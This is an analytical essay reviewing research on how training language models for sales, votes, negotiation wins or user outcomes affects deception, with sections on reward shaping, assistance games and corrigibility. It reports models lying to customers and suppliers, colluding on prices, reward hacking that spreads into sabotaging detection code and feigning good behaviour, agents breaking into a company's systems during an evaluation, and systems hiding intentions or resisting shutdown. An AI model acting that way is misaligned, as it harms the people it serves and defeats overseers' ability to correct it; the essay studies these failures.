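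A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played the audience. It took on 20 personas from an existing dataset, some of them film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each persona commented on both messages about an item before choosing one. El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices:

- Rejection fine-tuning, the method described earlier, trained the model on the winning message and the reasoning it had written beforehand.
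- Text feedback did the same, but also trained the model to predict the personas' comments, which might show it which parts of a message had worked.

GPT-4o then checked the test messages for five kinds of misconduct. In the table, "winners" means rejection fine-tuning and "comments" means text feedback. Win rates are against the untrained model, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Measure (%) | Qwen untrained | Qwen, winners | Qwen, comments | Llama untrained | Llama, winners | Llama, comments |
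|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** contests won | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| **Elections:** contests won | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| **Social media:** contests won | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
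| Disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Misconduct became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its untrained version. The exceptions are Llama's two figures for disinformation on social media, which fell while its posts became more popular. Qwen's corresponding figure rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. El and Zou report this as a 188.6% increase, which is correct but could mislead a reader who doesn't know that more than 95% of the posts still passed the check.

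The study's best-known figures also combine results from different models or training methods. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both are for Llama, but the sales gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populist language. Only the social media figures all come from one model and one method. El and Zou kept the same pairings in the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The "6.3% increase in sales" is the trained model's margin above an even split in head-to-head contests, where it won 56.3% of choices. It does not mean that a shop would sell 6.3% more.

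### How much the contests show

The sales result depends on very few messages. GPT-4o judged each set of 1,024 pitches three times. The published percentages convert to 18, 26 and 26 flagged pitches for the untrained Llama, and 28, 26 and 26 after text feedback, so the headline rise of 14.0% comes entirely from the first round. Qwen's increase under rejection fine-tuning is more consistent, from 11, 7 and 10 pitches to 17, 13 and 14, but still only about five pitches in a thousand.

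A larger test could settle whether these differences are real. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, a study would need about 36,000 pitches from each version of the model. For Qwen's rise from 0.91% to 1.43%, it would need about 6,700. Similar calculations suggest that most of the other changes in the table could also be due to chance. Qwen's rise in social media disinformation is a clear exception, and Llama's fall after text feedback is a less certain one. These calculations treat the messages from before and after training as unrelated samples. Comparing messages about the same item might reveal smaller effects.

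El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again for both models and both methods. These consistent increases are better evidence than any single figure, although comparisons with the same untrained model are not independent. The other results replicated less well. On average, election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

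The results with the second audience also weaken the idea that higher sales required more deception. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40–57% with the first audience, although its sales hardly improved, and by only 6–9% with the second, where it won up to 57.8% of contests. El and Zou found a strong correlation between success and misconduct in eight of ten cases, but each case compares only a few versions of one model.

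Two of the checks measured something narrower than their names suggest. For disinformation, GPT-4o looked for any number or statistic not in the source. This would catch an invented death toll, but also a true figure the model had learned elsewhere, and it would miss a false claim without numbers. In El and Zou's example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The check for populism looked for phrases such as "take back", which may be divisive without being deceptive. In the sales example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the listing didn't mention the material, which is much closer to what most people would call a false claim.

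El and Zou compared the judge's verdicts with human ones on 20 messages for each check. The verdicts matched on 18 of 20 messages in four of the checks and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. But half of the messages in these samples were positive cases, and samples this small cannot show how reliable a judge is when only one or two messages in a hundred break the rule.

Counting false statements is also an incomplete measure of deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared five measures with human ratings. The count of falsehoods correlated with the ratings at 0.61, and a measure of how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth correlated at 0.79. El and Zou checked only the messages, so they could have missed a pitch that misled buyers without breaking a rule.

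The simulated buyers chose between two pitches without receiving the product, so they could not discover that a case was not silicone, and nothing in the simulation penalised the claim that it was. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more and penalise invented claims. They also tested Llama's pitches on people, who preferred those from the version trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The calculated probability of a preference this large arising by chance is tiny, but the calculation assumes that all 925 choices were independent, when they came from 38 people judging 49 products. The test supports the claim that the sales gains carry over to people, but it did not measure whether the pitches misled anyone.

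### Training for profit in negotiations

A study of bargaining offers a partial replication with a different task and training method. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had a buyer and a seller haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each round both agents sent a message and named a price, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's offer reached the seller's. Suppose the seller will accept no less than $1 and the buyer will pay no more than $2. At a price p, the rewards are

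seller's reward = (p − 1) / (2 − 1)

buyer's reward = (2 − p) / (2 − 1).

A price of $1.50 gives each of them 0.5, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in one role at a time, against an untrained opponent that did not know the trained model's limit. Training the buyer lowered the price by about 0.45 on this scale, or 45 cents in the example. Training the seller raised it by 0.35 with one reinforcement learning method and 0.47 with another. With the second method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer would have done better to walk away.

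GPT-5.2, which had access to both limits, rated honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being fully helpful even against one's own interests. A score of 2 meant withholding information without lying. Training, which did not reward deception, reduced the buyer's honesty score by 0.35 and the seller's by up to 0.72. But Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that the change after training appeared mainly in the offers. In their example, the trained model's messages were as bland as before, while its prices became more extreme. GPT-5.2 may therefore have given some hard bargaining a lower score as if it were dishonesty.

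They also trained a single model to play both roles against itself, with each side trying to get a larger share of the gains from a trade. This reduced the total gains by up to 0.14 of those available, because the two sides more often failed to agree. When they do agree, the price only divides the gains, so a tougher agent need not reduce the total.

*Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for its profit from negotiating with several buyers at once, each of whom could buy one product. The trained seller matched or beat much larger models on profit. It also became better at matching products to the buyers who valued them most, which suggests that some of its success came from a legitimate skill. The paper measured profit, matching and obedience to the rules of the negotiation, but not honesty, so it doesn't show whether the seller also learned to mislead buyers.

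### Models told to win

A model can also deceive because of a goal in its instructions, even if it was not trained on that goal. Well-known examples come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In its Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model runs a vending business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and answering emails. Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and instructed it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader. It also promised a customer a refund and did not pay it, lied to suppliers to get better prices, and coordinated prices with rival businesses in a version that included them.

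These results show what the model could do under an unusually open-ended instruction. They do not show that rewarding profit had changed its behaviour, because Andon Labs had not trained it to run the business. Other parts of its training may have contributed to the results, but the simulation does not show which ones. The model may also have recognised that the business was simulated, in which case it might treat real customers differently.

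*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces a more controlled test, KnownLieBench. It contains 112 customer-service cases. In 64 of them, the customer is owed something, such as a refund to her card. Before each conversation, the model answered a neutral question about what the customer was owed. The researchers scored only conversations where it had answered correctly, to rule out ignorance as the reason for a false denial. After the question, they gave the model a private note with a reason to deny the claim. In the refund case, they asked it to avoid paying by any means available in the conversation, but did not mention lying.

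Given this incentive, the 18 models lied in about a quarter of the scored conversations on average. When the instructions told them to deny the claim and make up a reason, the average rose to about 69%. The models varied widely, and GPT-5.5 never lied under either instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash, talking to distrustful customers, lied in 9% of conversations with the incentive alone and 88% when told to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half even without being told to.

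The researchers also varied how much the simulated customer trusted the model. Among the 11 models that lied most, the lying rate stayed near 38% whether or not the customer was trusting, even though suspicious customers caught 72% of the lies and trusting ones caught 32%. There was little reason to expect the models to adjust to the customer, since they had received no reward for getting away with a lie in these conversations. Training on the outcome could teach them to do so, by the mechanism described in the previous section.

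Allowing a model to deceive does not always help it win. *Evolving Deception* (2026) tested agents that bid against each other for work. When the instructions allowed deception, the more successful models' messages contained more of it (0.62 on one measure, up from 0.36), but their win rate fell from 80% to 66%. Training on wins would presumably have reinforced the less deceptive style, which still involved some deception.

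### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trained one copy of a model to win and another to benefit the buyer, with everything else the same, so it is hard to say how much of the extra deception comes from competition. El and Zou also did not train a model on randomly chosen pitches, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning itself.

The KnownLieBench researchers came closest. They trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on its own conversations, one on those that ended as the company preferred and the other on those that ended with the customer getting what she was owed. They then tested both on new cases, with the company's incentive still in the instructions. They used two training methods. The simpler one imitated the selected conversations, and the other, direct preference optimisation, learned from pairs of better and worse ones.

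| Training | Rate of lying, by imitation | Rate of lying, by comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 51% |
| Company's preferred outcome | 52% | 50% |
| Outcome owed to the customer | 40% | 45% |

Only the fall to 40% was statistically clear (95% interval for the reduction: 3 to 18 percentage points). Rewarding the company's outcome did not measurably increase lying. This is some evidence against the view that any reward for winning against a customer's interests makes a model more deceptive, but the test was weak. The untrained model already lied often, and it reached the company's outcome in only 10% of conversations, compared with 49% for the customer's, so the model rewarded for the company's outcome had fewer successes to learn from. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning during live conversations, but neither reward had a clear effect after 50 steps.

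The reduction in lying is encouraging for people who want to train on benefit, though a refund owed under a written policy is an easy benefit to define. The reward also penalized the lie almost directly, because a model that falsely denies a refund will usually fail to pay it. Rewarding good purchases might reduce deception less, because an adviser can recommend the right television and still exaggerate its picture quality.

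Rewarding honesty according to a judge's verdict worked worse. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to label conversations as honest or deceptive and trained the model to imitate the honest ones. The rate of lying under the incentive barely changed, from 47% to 45%. In conversations without the incentive, the remaining lies succeeded 76% of the time, up from 41%, a change that counting lies alone would not have revealed. Training on the deceptive conversations instead raised the success rate to 77%, so the researchers attribute the change to something the two sets of conversations had in common.

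A proper comparison should take little computing time, since El and Zou needed only one or two hours on a single graphics processor to train each version of a model. Researchers could give each simulated buyer a stated requirement, let the buyer find out whether the product met it, and reward one copy of the model for sales and another for suitable purchases. A third copy, trained on random pitches, would show the effect of fine-tuning alone. All three could then write tens of thousands of pitches about the same products, and people could check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

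### Training on task success

When a program scores a model's work, as it can for code, the model has no rival to beat, but it can still cheat. Several studies have found that learning to cheat can change how a model behaves in other situations. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with flattery. In a later test, the model altered its own reward in only 45 of 32,768 attempts, but it had never been trained to do so.

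*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, found a much stronger effect. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of other misconduct, although its rewards had not depended on that misconduct. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the code in 12% of attempts. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its reasoning included plans to appear better behaved than it was.

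The result shows that a habit of cheating can spread, but not how often it does so in ordinary training. MacDiarmid and colleagues made the behaviour easier to study by choosing vulnerable tasks and giving the model information about cheating. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, provides some independent support for the finding. They trained GPT-4.1 and other models to imitate about a thousand examples of mostly harmless cheating, such as stuffing a text with the words a grader was looking for. Some of the trained models then gave answers about wanting power or avoiding being shut down. However, those models learned to cheat from examples rather than by discovering that cheating was rewarded. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR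 concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried several ways to stop the misconduct from spreading. After ordinary RLHF on chat conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools, so a tester who only chatted with it would have thought the problem was solved. Safety training on a wider range of situations worked better. Preventing the cheating also worked, but it requires developers to find the weaknesses in their tasks before the model exploits them.

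The most surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these particular tasks, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its misconduct on the other tests fell by 75–90%. The researchers' explanation is that human writing associates cheating with other bad behaviour, so a model that learns to cheat against its instructions may learn the other behaviour too. Giving it permission to cheat makes this less likely.

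If this explanation is right, the spread of misconduct depends on how the task is described as well as on what earns the reward. The same would apply to a benefit score, because a model could learn to raise reported well-being without helping anyone. Inoculation prompting might keep that habit from spreading to the model's other work, but the people it was supposed to help would be no better off.

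## Training on later outcomes instead of immediate approval

Training on later outcomes should give no reward for a pleasing falsehood that the user later sees through. But some outcomes take a long time to appear. A shop can ask for a rating once a television arrives, while someone who asks an assistant for relationship advice may need months to find out whether it was good. By then she may have read hundreds of replies, and the developer has to work out which of them helped. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

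### Tracing an outcome to a reply

Suppose a user reads 100 replies in a month and then reports how well the month went. Suppose also that events outside the chat account for 90% of the variation in such reports, and the replies account for the other 10% in equal and independent shares. Each reply then explains 0.1% of the variation. To detect the effect of a single choice, such as comforting the user on the first evening instead of questioning her, a developer would need reports from about 7,800 users whose assistants had faced the same choice.

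Reinforcement learning can avoid testing each choice separately. It makes every reply from a person's good months more likely and every reply from their bad months less likely. Helpful replies appear more often in good months, so over many months they become more likely. Replies that made no difference appear equally often in both, so their changes roughly cancel. AlphaZero learned from games whose only reward came at the end, but it could play millions of them against itself. Reports on how people's months went are far scarcer, and Anderson and colleagues warn that training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful.

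### Cheap and expensive signals

Their main example is a user who keeps asking an assistant to interpret ambiguous romantic signals. A rater who sees one exchange will probably like the comforting answer, "They're probably just busy...don't overthink it." That answer may be fine the first time, but repeated over weeks, it can keep the user from facing the situation honestly. Ratings of single replies would not penalize this effect, so Anderson and colleagues suggest several ways to build a signal that would.

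The cheapest method is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being. A judge could check whether the reply helps her live with not knowing, invites her to consider the other person's point of view, and comforts her without endorsing her interpretation. Scoring is immediate, but someone first has to show that the scores predict how people fare. A model could also learn the wording without the substance, for example by ending every reply with "How might he see it?"

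A more demanding method is to train a value model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. If users who ask for the same reassurance five times usually regret it, the predicted outcome should get worse as the requests pile up, and the developer can use that change as feedback on the latest reply. The developer needs outcomes for enough conversations to train the value model, which can then predict the rest. However, its predictions may reflect the user more than the assistant. Calm people may do better whatever the assistant tells them, so an assistant that made users sound calm could raise its score without improving their lives.

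The method that takes the most resources compares whole conversations and favours those that ended in less regret or greater clarity. It doesn't require judging individual replies, but it does require collecting outcomes over weeks or months. Because credit goes to the whole conversation, training also reinforces its bad replies along with the good ones until many comparisons average out the effect.

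Anderson and colleagues would combine these signals with separate targets for helpfulness, emotional support, truthfulness, well-judged uncertainty and the user's control over her own decisions. They would also set explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. They propose this in a position paper and do not report training a model this way there.

### Potential-based shaping

A developer who has a value model must decide how to turn its predictions into rewards. The obvious method, rewarding the assistant with the predicted outcome after each reply, gives it an incentive to keep the user talking. If the prediction stays at 6 out of 10, ten more replies earn another 60 points. The same problem kept the agent described earlier in painful training forever, because its learned reward function gave it points for being on the way to the goal.

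Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, avoids this by paying only for changes in the prediction. At each step the system receives an extra reward of

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

The potential Φ can be the value model's prediction, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ = 1 and the potential is 0 once the conversation is over, the rewards for a short exchange might look like this.

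| Event | Prediction afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The user describes the situation | 5 | – |
| The assistant reassures her | 4 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| The assistant asks what has actually happened | 6 | 6 − 4 = +2 |
| She reports an outcome of 7 a month later | – | 7 − 6 = +1 |

The rewards add up to 2, which is the real outcome of 7 minus the first prediction of 5. The value model made that prediction before the assistant replied, so subtracting it cannot change which way of replying scores highest. The intermediate predictions cancel even if they are wrong. If the value model scored reassurance too highly and predicted 9 after the first reply, the rewards would be +4, −3 and +1, which still add up to 2. Shaping therefore gives early feedback without changing which behaviour is best, although a poor value model can still slow learning.

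Shaping does not make the final outcome a better measure of benefit. If the assistant can get a better report from the user by persuading her that she was right to wait, shaping will help it learn to do so sooner. Anderson and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that developers still have to specify the long-term objective themselves.

The cancellation also depends on getting the final report, and many people never answer a follow-up survey. If a user never reports back and the developer counts the last prediction as her outcome, the total reward becomes the last prediction minus the first. The assistant then learns to raise the value model's prediction, which is a proxy like any other reward model's score.

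### Noise and product design

Critics of training on outcomes say that follow-up data are too noisy, biased and sparse to train on, and that collecting them invites surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult but argue that the alternative is worse, because companies already train on engagement and retention, which also shapes people's lives over the long term, and nobody audits the effects. The researchers propose collecting a minimal amount of data from users who opt in, using it first to evaluate models, and training on it only after validating it.

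This is a good reason to measure outcomes, but the measurements may not contain enough information for training. Even if engagement is a bad target, well-being surveys may be too noisy to replace it.

Other critics would leave training alone and change the product, which is quicker to revise and easier to govern. Anderson and colleagues also want product changes. Their assistant would watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep, growing certainty from weak evidence, or reliance on it for ordinary decisions. It would then slow the conversation down, name the pattern or ask whether the user wanted to be challenged, and it would suggest outside support if the problem grew.

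They think such measures will not last on their own, because a model trained for immediate approval will keep counteracting them and later rounds of optimisation may gradually remove them. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment comparing the two approaches. The strong effect of instructions in the HumaneBench tests supports the case for product design, but it also means that one changed instruction could undo the protection.

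### Simulating the consequences

Waiting for real outcomes takes time, and letting people suffer the results of bad advice raises ethical problems, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), produced the delayed ratings described earlier. After a simulated user makes a decision, a language model serving as a world model predicts the outcome. The simulated user then compares two such experiences, including their outcomes, and the adviser trains on these preferences.

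A rating at the end of a chat depends on what the user expects to happen, and the adviser can influence that expectation. The simulated outcome is meant to be independent of the adviser's claims. If the world model is not given the conversation, a false claim about a television cannot change the outcome it simulates. Liang and colleagues conclude that even a flawed world model gives the adviser no incentive to distort anything, because the model's mistakes do not depend on what the adviser says.

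They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with the adviser's own much smaller model. On their scale from −1 to 1, where buying nothing scores 0, users scored −0.71 when the adviser was trained by reinforcement learning on immediate ratings. Users scored 0.18 when it was trained on outcomes from the large world model and 0.12 when the outcomes came from the small one, so the weaker simulation kept most of the improvement.

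The world model's mistakes can still train the adviser to give bad advice, even when the adviser did not cause them. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that an extended warranty always pays for itself. The adviser cannot increase its reward by deceiving the world model, but it will learn to recommend warranties, and it may do so without any deception. The simulated user also considers the conversation when choosing between experiences, so the adviser could still gain some reward by being charming.

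Personal advice is harder to simulate this way. A television's resolution is the same whatever an adviser says about it, but the effect of a month of reassurance depends on the conversation. A world model would have to read the adviser's replies to predict their effect on the user, so the adviser could learn to write replies that mislead the model. Liang and colleagues tested only advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, and they acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more adaptive simulations.

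The human study described earlier shows that the gains from simulated outcomes can carry over to people, but it was a narrow test. The researchers used only ten shopping scenarios and chose the requirement in each. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and received answers the models had written in advance. A participant counted as regretting a purchase if she chose to return the product after learning whether it met the requirement. Training on shopping also had little effect on sycophancy. On a benchmark of how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, the original model scored 68.5%, the model trained on immediate ratings 70.0% and the one trained with hindsight 66.7%.

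A developer must also choose the horizon, which is how long to wait before asking for a rating. Liang and colleagues prove that if a person sees N steps of the consequences, the comparison between two ways of advising her is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

Suppose each step is a day and daily rewards range from 0 to 1. If each day matters 90% as much as the one before, the total reward can be at most 10 points, and a rating after 30 days misses at most 0.4 of those points. If the figure is 99%, the total can reach 100 points, and a rating after 30 days could miss 73 of them. A month's follow-up may therefore be long enough to judge a television purchase but far too short to judge career advice.

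### Rewards built from real-world measurements

Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, want to go further. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they propose that AI systems learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates advice before anyone has tried it. A system trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded rewards", which are based on what happens in the world after the system acts. A health assistant might learn from heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. People's reports also count if they describe a consequence, such as whether a cake tasted good or a headache faded.

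No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest combining several into a reward. A neural network would choose and weight the measurements according to the user's goal, and the user's feedback would then adjust the network. The assistant would maximise the current reward, while the system as a whole would adjust that reward to make the user more satisfied.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to help her get fitter, and the reward starts as her daily steps in thousands plus her hours of sleep. A moderate routine of 8,000 steps and 8 hours' sleep scores 16. A harsh one of 14,000 steps and 5 hours' sleep scores 19, so the assistant pushes her towards that. She complains that she is exhausted, and the network that sets the reward triples the weight on sleep. The moderate routine now scores 8 + 24 = 32 and the harsh one 14 + 15 = 29, so the assistant changes its advice.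 Her one complaint changes what the assistant learns from all her daily measurements, which is why Silver and Sutton think a little human feedback could guide a great deal of learning.

They also think the arrangement would be safer than a fixed reward. An AI system told to maximise paperclips might consume the world's resources, but one whose reward responded to signs of human concern could change course before that happened. They compare this to how people revise the targets they set for each other when someone games the targets, and they admit that the arrangement offers no guarantee.

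Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems of this kind, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future systems will rely on reinforcement learning, but he rejects the idea that making them care about people is a simple matter. His argument has three main steps:

1. A capable enough system that maximised any mixture of such measurements would do something terrible. Forcing the user to exercise, for instance, would improve most measurements of fitness.
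2. Adjusting the weights only moves the system from one dangerous reward to another. If satisfaction is the final target, the system can pressure or change the user until she gives better feedback.
3. Developers can correct today's systems by trial and error, but a system that plans well enough will foresee the correction as an obstacle. It may then hide its intentions until nobody can stop it.

The dispute is over whether correction comes in time. In the fitness example, correction works because the user notices her exhaustion and complains, and the assistant does nothing to prevent the complaint. If the assistant convinced her that exhaustion was a sign of progress, it would keep its original reward. Even the small model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to manipulate simulated users, so this does not require superhuman planning.

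Byrnes's claim that every mixture would be disastrous is harder to assess, because he supports it with examples rather than a proof, and it concerns systems much more capable than a fitness coach. He considers limiting rewards to short periods, such as fitness over the next hour. That would reduce the incentive for elaborate schemes, but it would also remove the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive. He thinks a safe reward probably exists, perhaps one modelled on human social instincts, but says nobody yet knows how to write it.

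### What companies reward now

Recommender systems already train on delayed results. Pinterest, a site where people collect images, wants users to come back, but a return visit is a late and ambiguous sign of whether any one recommendation was good. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company looked for earlier signals that predict return visits.

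The researchers studied people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% then became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. They used a statistical model to predict who would do so from their behaviour on a single day. Given one person who became a regular user and one who did not, the model ranked them correctly 65–70% of the time. People who saved Pins and explored related ones in depth were more likely to become regular users. People who skimmed many topics also seemed more likely to, but were less likely once the researchers adjusted for how much each person had seen.

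Pinterest turned these findings into what it calls downstream rewards. One of them credits a recommendation with the useful actions that follow it in the same session:

reward = Σ γ^(i−1) × value of the action at step i.

With γ = 0.9 and a value of 1 for each save or download, a Pin that leads to a save two steps later and a download four steps later receives a reward of 0.9 + 0.73 = 1.63. Another reward penalises Pins that people open and abandon within a second. Wang and colleagues report that these rewards improved engagement and retention in online experiments, and Pinterest now uses them in its home feed, search, related Pins and notifications.

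This is evidence that a company can replace a late outcome with early signals at very large scale. But the outcome is still engagement, which Pinterest can record automatically as return visits. Nobody automatically records whether a person's life has improved. Return visits don't show this, because people may return to a site that helps them plan a kitchen or to one they can't stop using. A useful product may even lose its users, as the mental health app in the Mexican trial did.

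The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, announced in 2024, chose to measure outcomes closer to benefit, such as well-being, hostility between political groups and knowledge of the news. It invited teams to design better ways of ordering social media feeds and planned to test the best entries on volunteers through a browser extension, which does not require the platform's cooperation. Comparing whole ranking systems requires far fewer survey answers than scoring each post would, but platforms can ignore the results.

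OpenAI's stated aims for ChatGPT have become longer-term. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. After withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI also said it was changing how it used feedback and improving how it measured long-term usefulness. The same post announced reminders to take breaks, which change the product, not the training signal.

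OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to something useful. This raises the same problem Pinterest had, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the sycophantic model. OpenAI has not said that it trains on return visits, but doing so could reward sycophancy, the fault it had just withdrawn a model to fix.

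Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has changed its training. In October 2025 the company reported that it had updated ChatGPT's main model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, and that replies in sensitive conversations fell short of its standards 65–80% less often. It also added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its routine safety tests. But the reported improvement comes from judging replies against written standards, which resembles the easiest-to-collect signal that Anderson and colleagues propose. OpenAI has not published evidence that it trains ChatGPT on how users' lives go after the conversation, or that users of the updated model fare better.

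## Training without a fixed measure of benefit

A developer who trains a system on return visits, survey answers or judges' scores must decide in advance what counts as benefit. Some researchers try to avoid that decision by leaving the system uncertain about what a person wants, rewarding it for increasing what the person can do, or training it to follow a description of good behaviour in ordinary language.

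### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) formalizes Russell's proposal that machines should pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what they are. It describes a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. At the start, both players know how likely each value of θ is, but only the human knows the actual value. At each step, both players act, see what the other did and receive the same reward, which is the human's. The robot therefore has a reason to learn about θ, even without a rule requiring it to.

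In one of their examples, the robot makes office supplies. It can produce 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the robot has to act at once, 90 of one item is worth 45 on average and 50 of each is always worth 50, so it makes the mixture. If it could learn θ first, it would make only paperclips when θ was above 5/9, only staples when θ was below 4/9, and the mixture in between. The average value would rise from 50 to 67.8, so asking is worthwhile if the interruption reduces the value to the human by less than 17.8.

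A robot that was certain θ was 0.6 would expect to gain nothing by asking. It would make 90 paperclips, which are worth 54 if it is right but only 18 if θ is really 0.2.

The human can also reveal θ through her actions. In the original example, she makes two items herself while the robot watches. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1. Suppose the robot assumes she makes whichever pair is worth more to her. If she makes two staples, it will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better by making one of each, which loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. People who understand how a system learns may therefore behave differently when it is watching, and a system that ignores this can draw the wrong conclusion about what they want.

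### An assistant that builds houses

Earlier researchers had applied assistance games only to problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied them to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A player copies a house that only she can see, and an assistant helps by placing and breaking blocks. Both gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each incorrect change.

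A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's changes early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own changes helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by stopping the player from building and placing the blocks itself. In their own method, which adapts AlphaZero, a neural network learns to predict the hidden house and the player's next action, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves.

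With a simulated player, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's own building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. People then built the same house alone, with each assistant, and with a human expert. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the imitator at 1.7 and the expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often broke the other wrong ones. The imitator was a weak comparison because its examples of expert help came from only nine sessions. The researchers did not test an assistant trained with RLHF.

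Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive that RLHF creates. In their building game, misleading the player might win her approval, but it would not put the right blocks in place. This works because the researchers knew which house she was copying and could score every block against it during training, even though the assistant was uncertain about the goal.

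For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing the house with a written description of a task. One language model would play the user and another, which could see the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. It would have less reason to fool the user, but it could still gain by fooling the judge. They propose this as future work and have not tested it.

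### When the model of the person is wrong

To infer what someone wants from her actions, an assistant must assume something about how people act. If that assumption is wrong, the assistant pursues a mistaken idea of her goals, and the proxy problem returns. For example, an assistant that assumes people choose rationally will conclude from the smoker's purchases that he wants to smoke, and will become more confident with each packet he buys.

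Uncertainty does not help if the truth lies outside the range the system considers. Suppose a programming error makes the office robot consider only values of θ above 0.6, when the true value is 0.2. Nothing it observes can bring its estimate below 0.6, so it makes 90 paperclips worth 18 instead of 90 staples worth 72. If the human objects, it can only treat her objection as a mistake. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives related examples in which an error in the set of possible rewards removes a system's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

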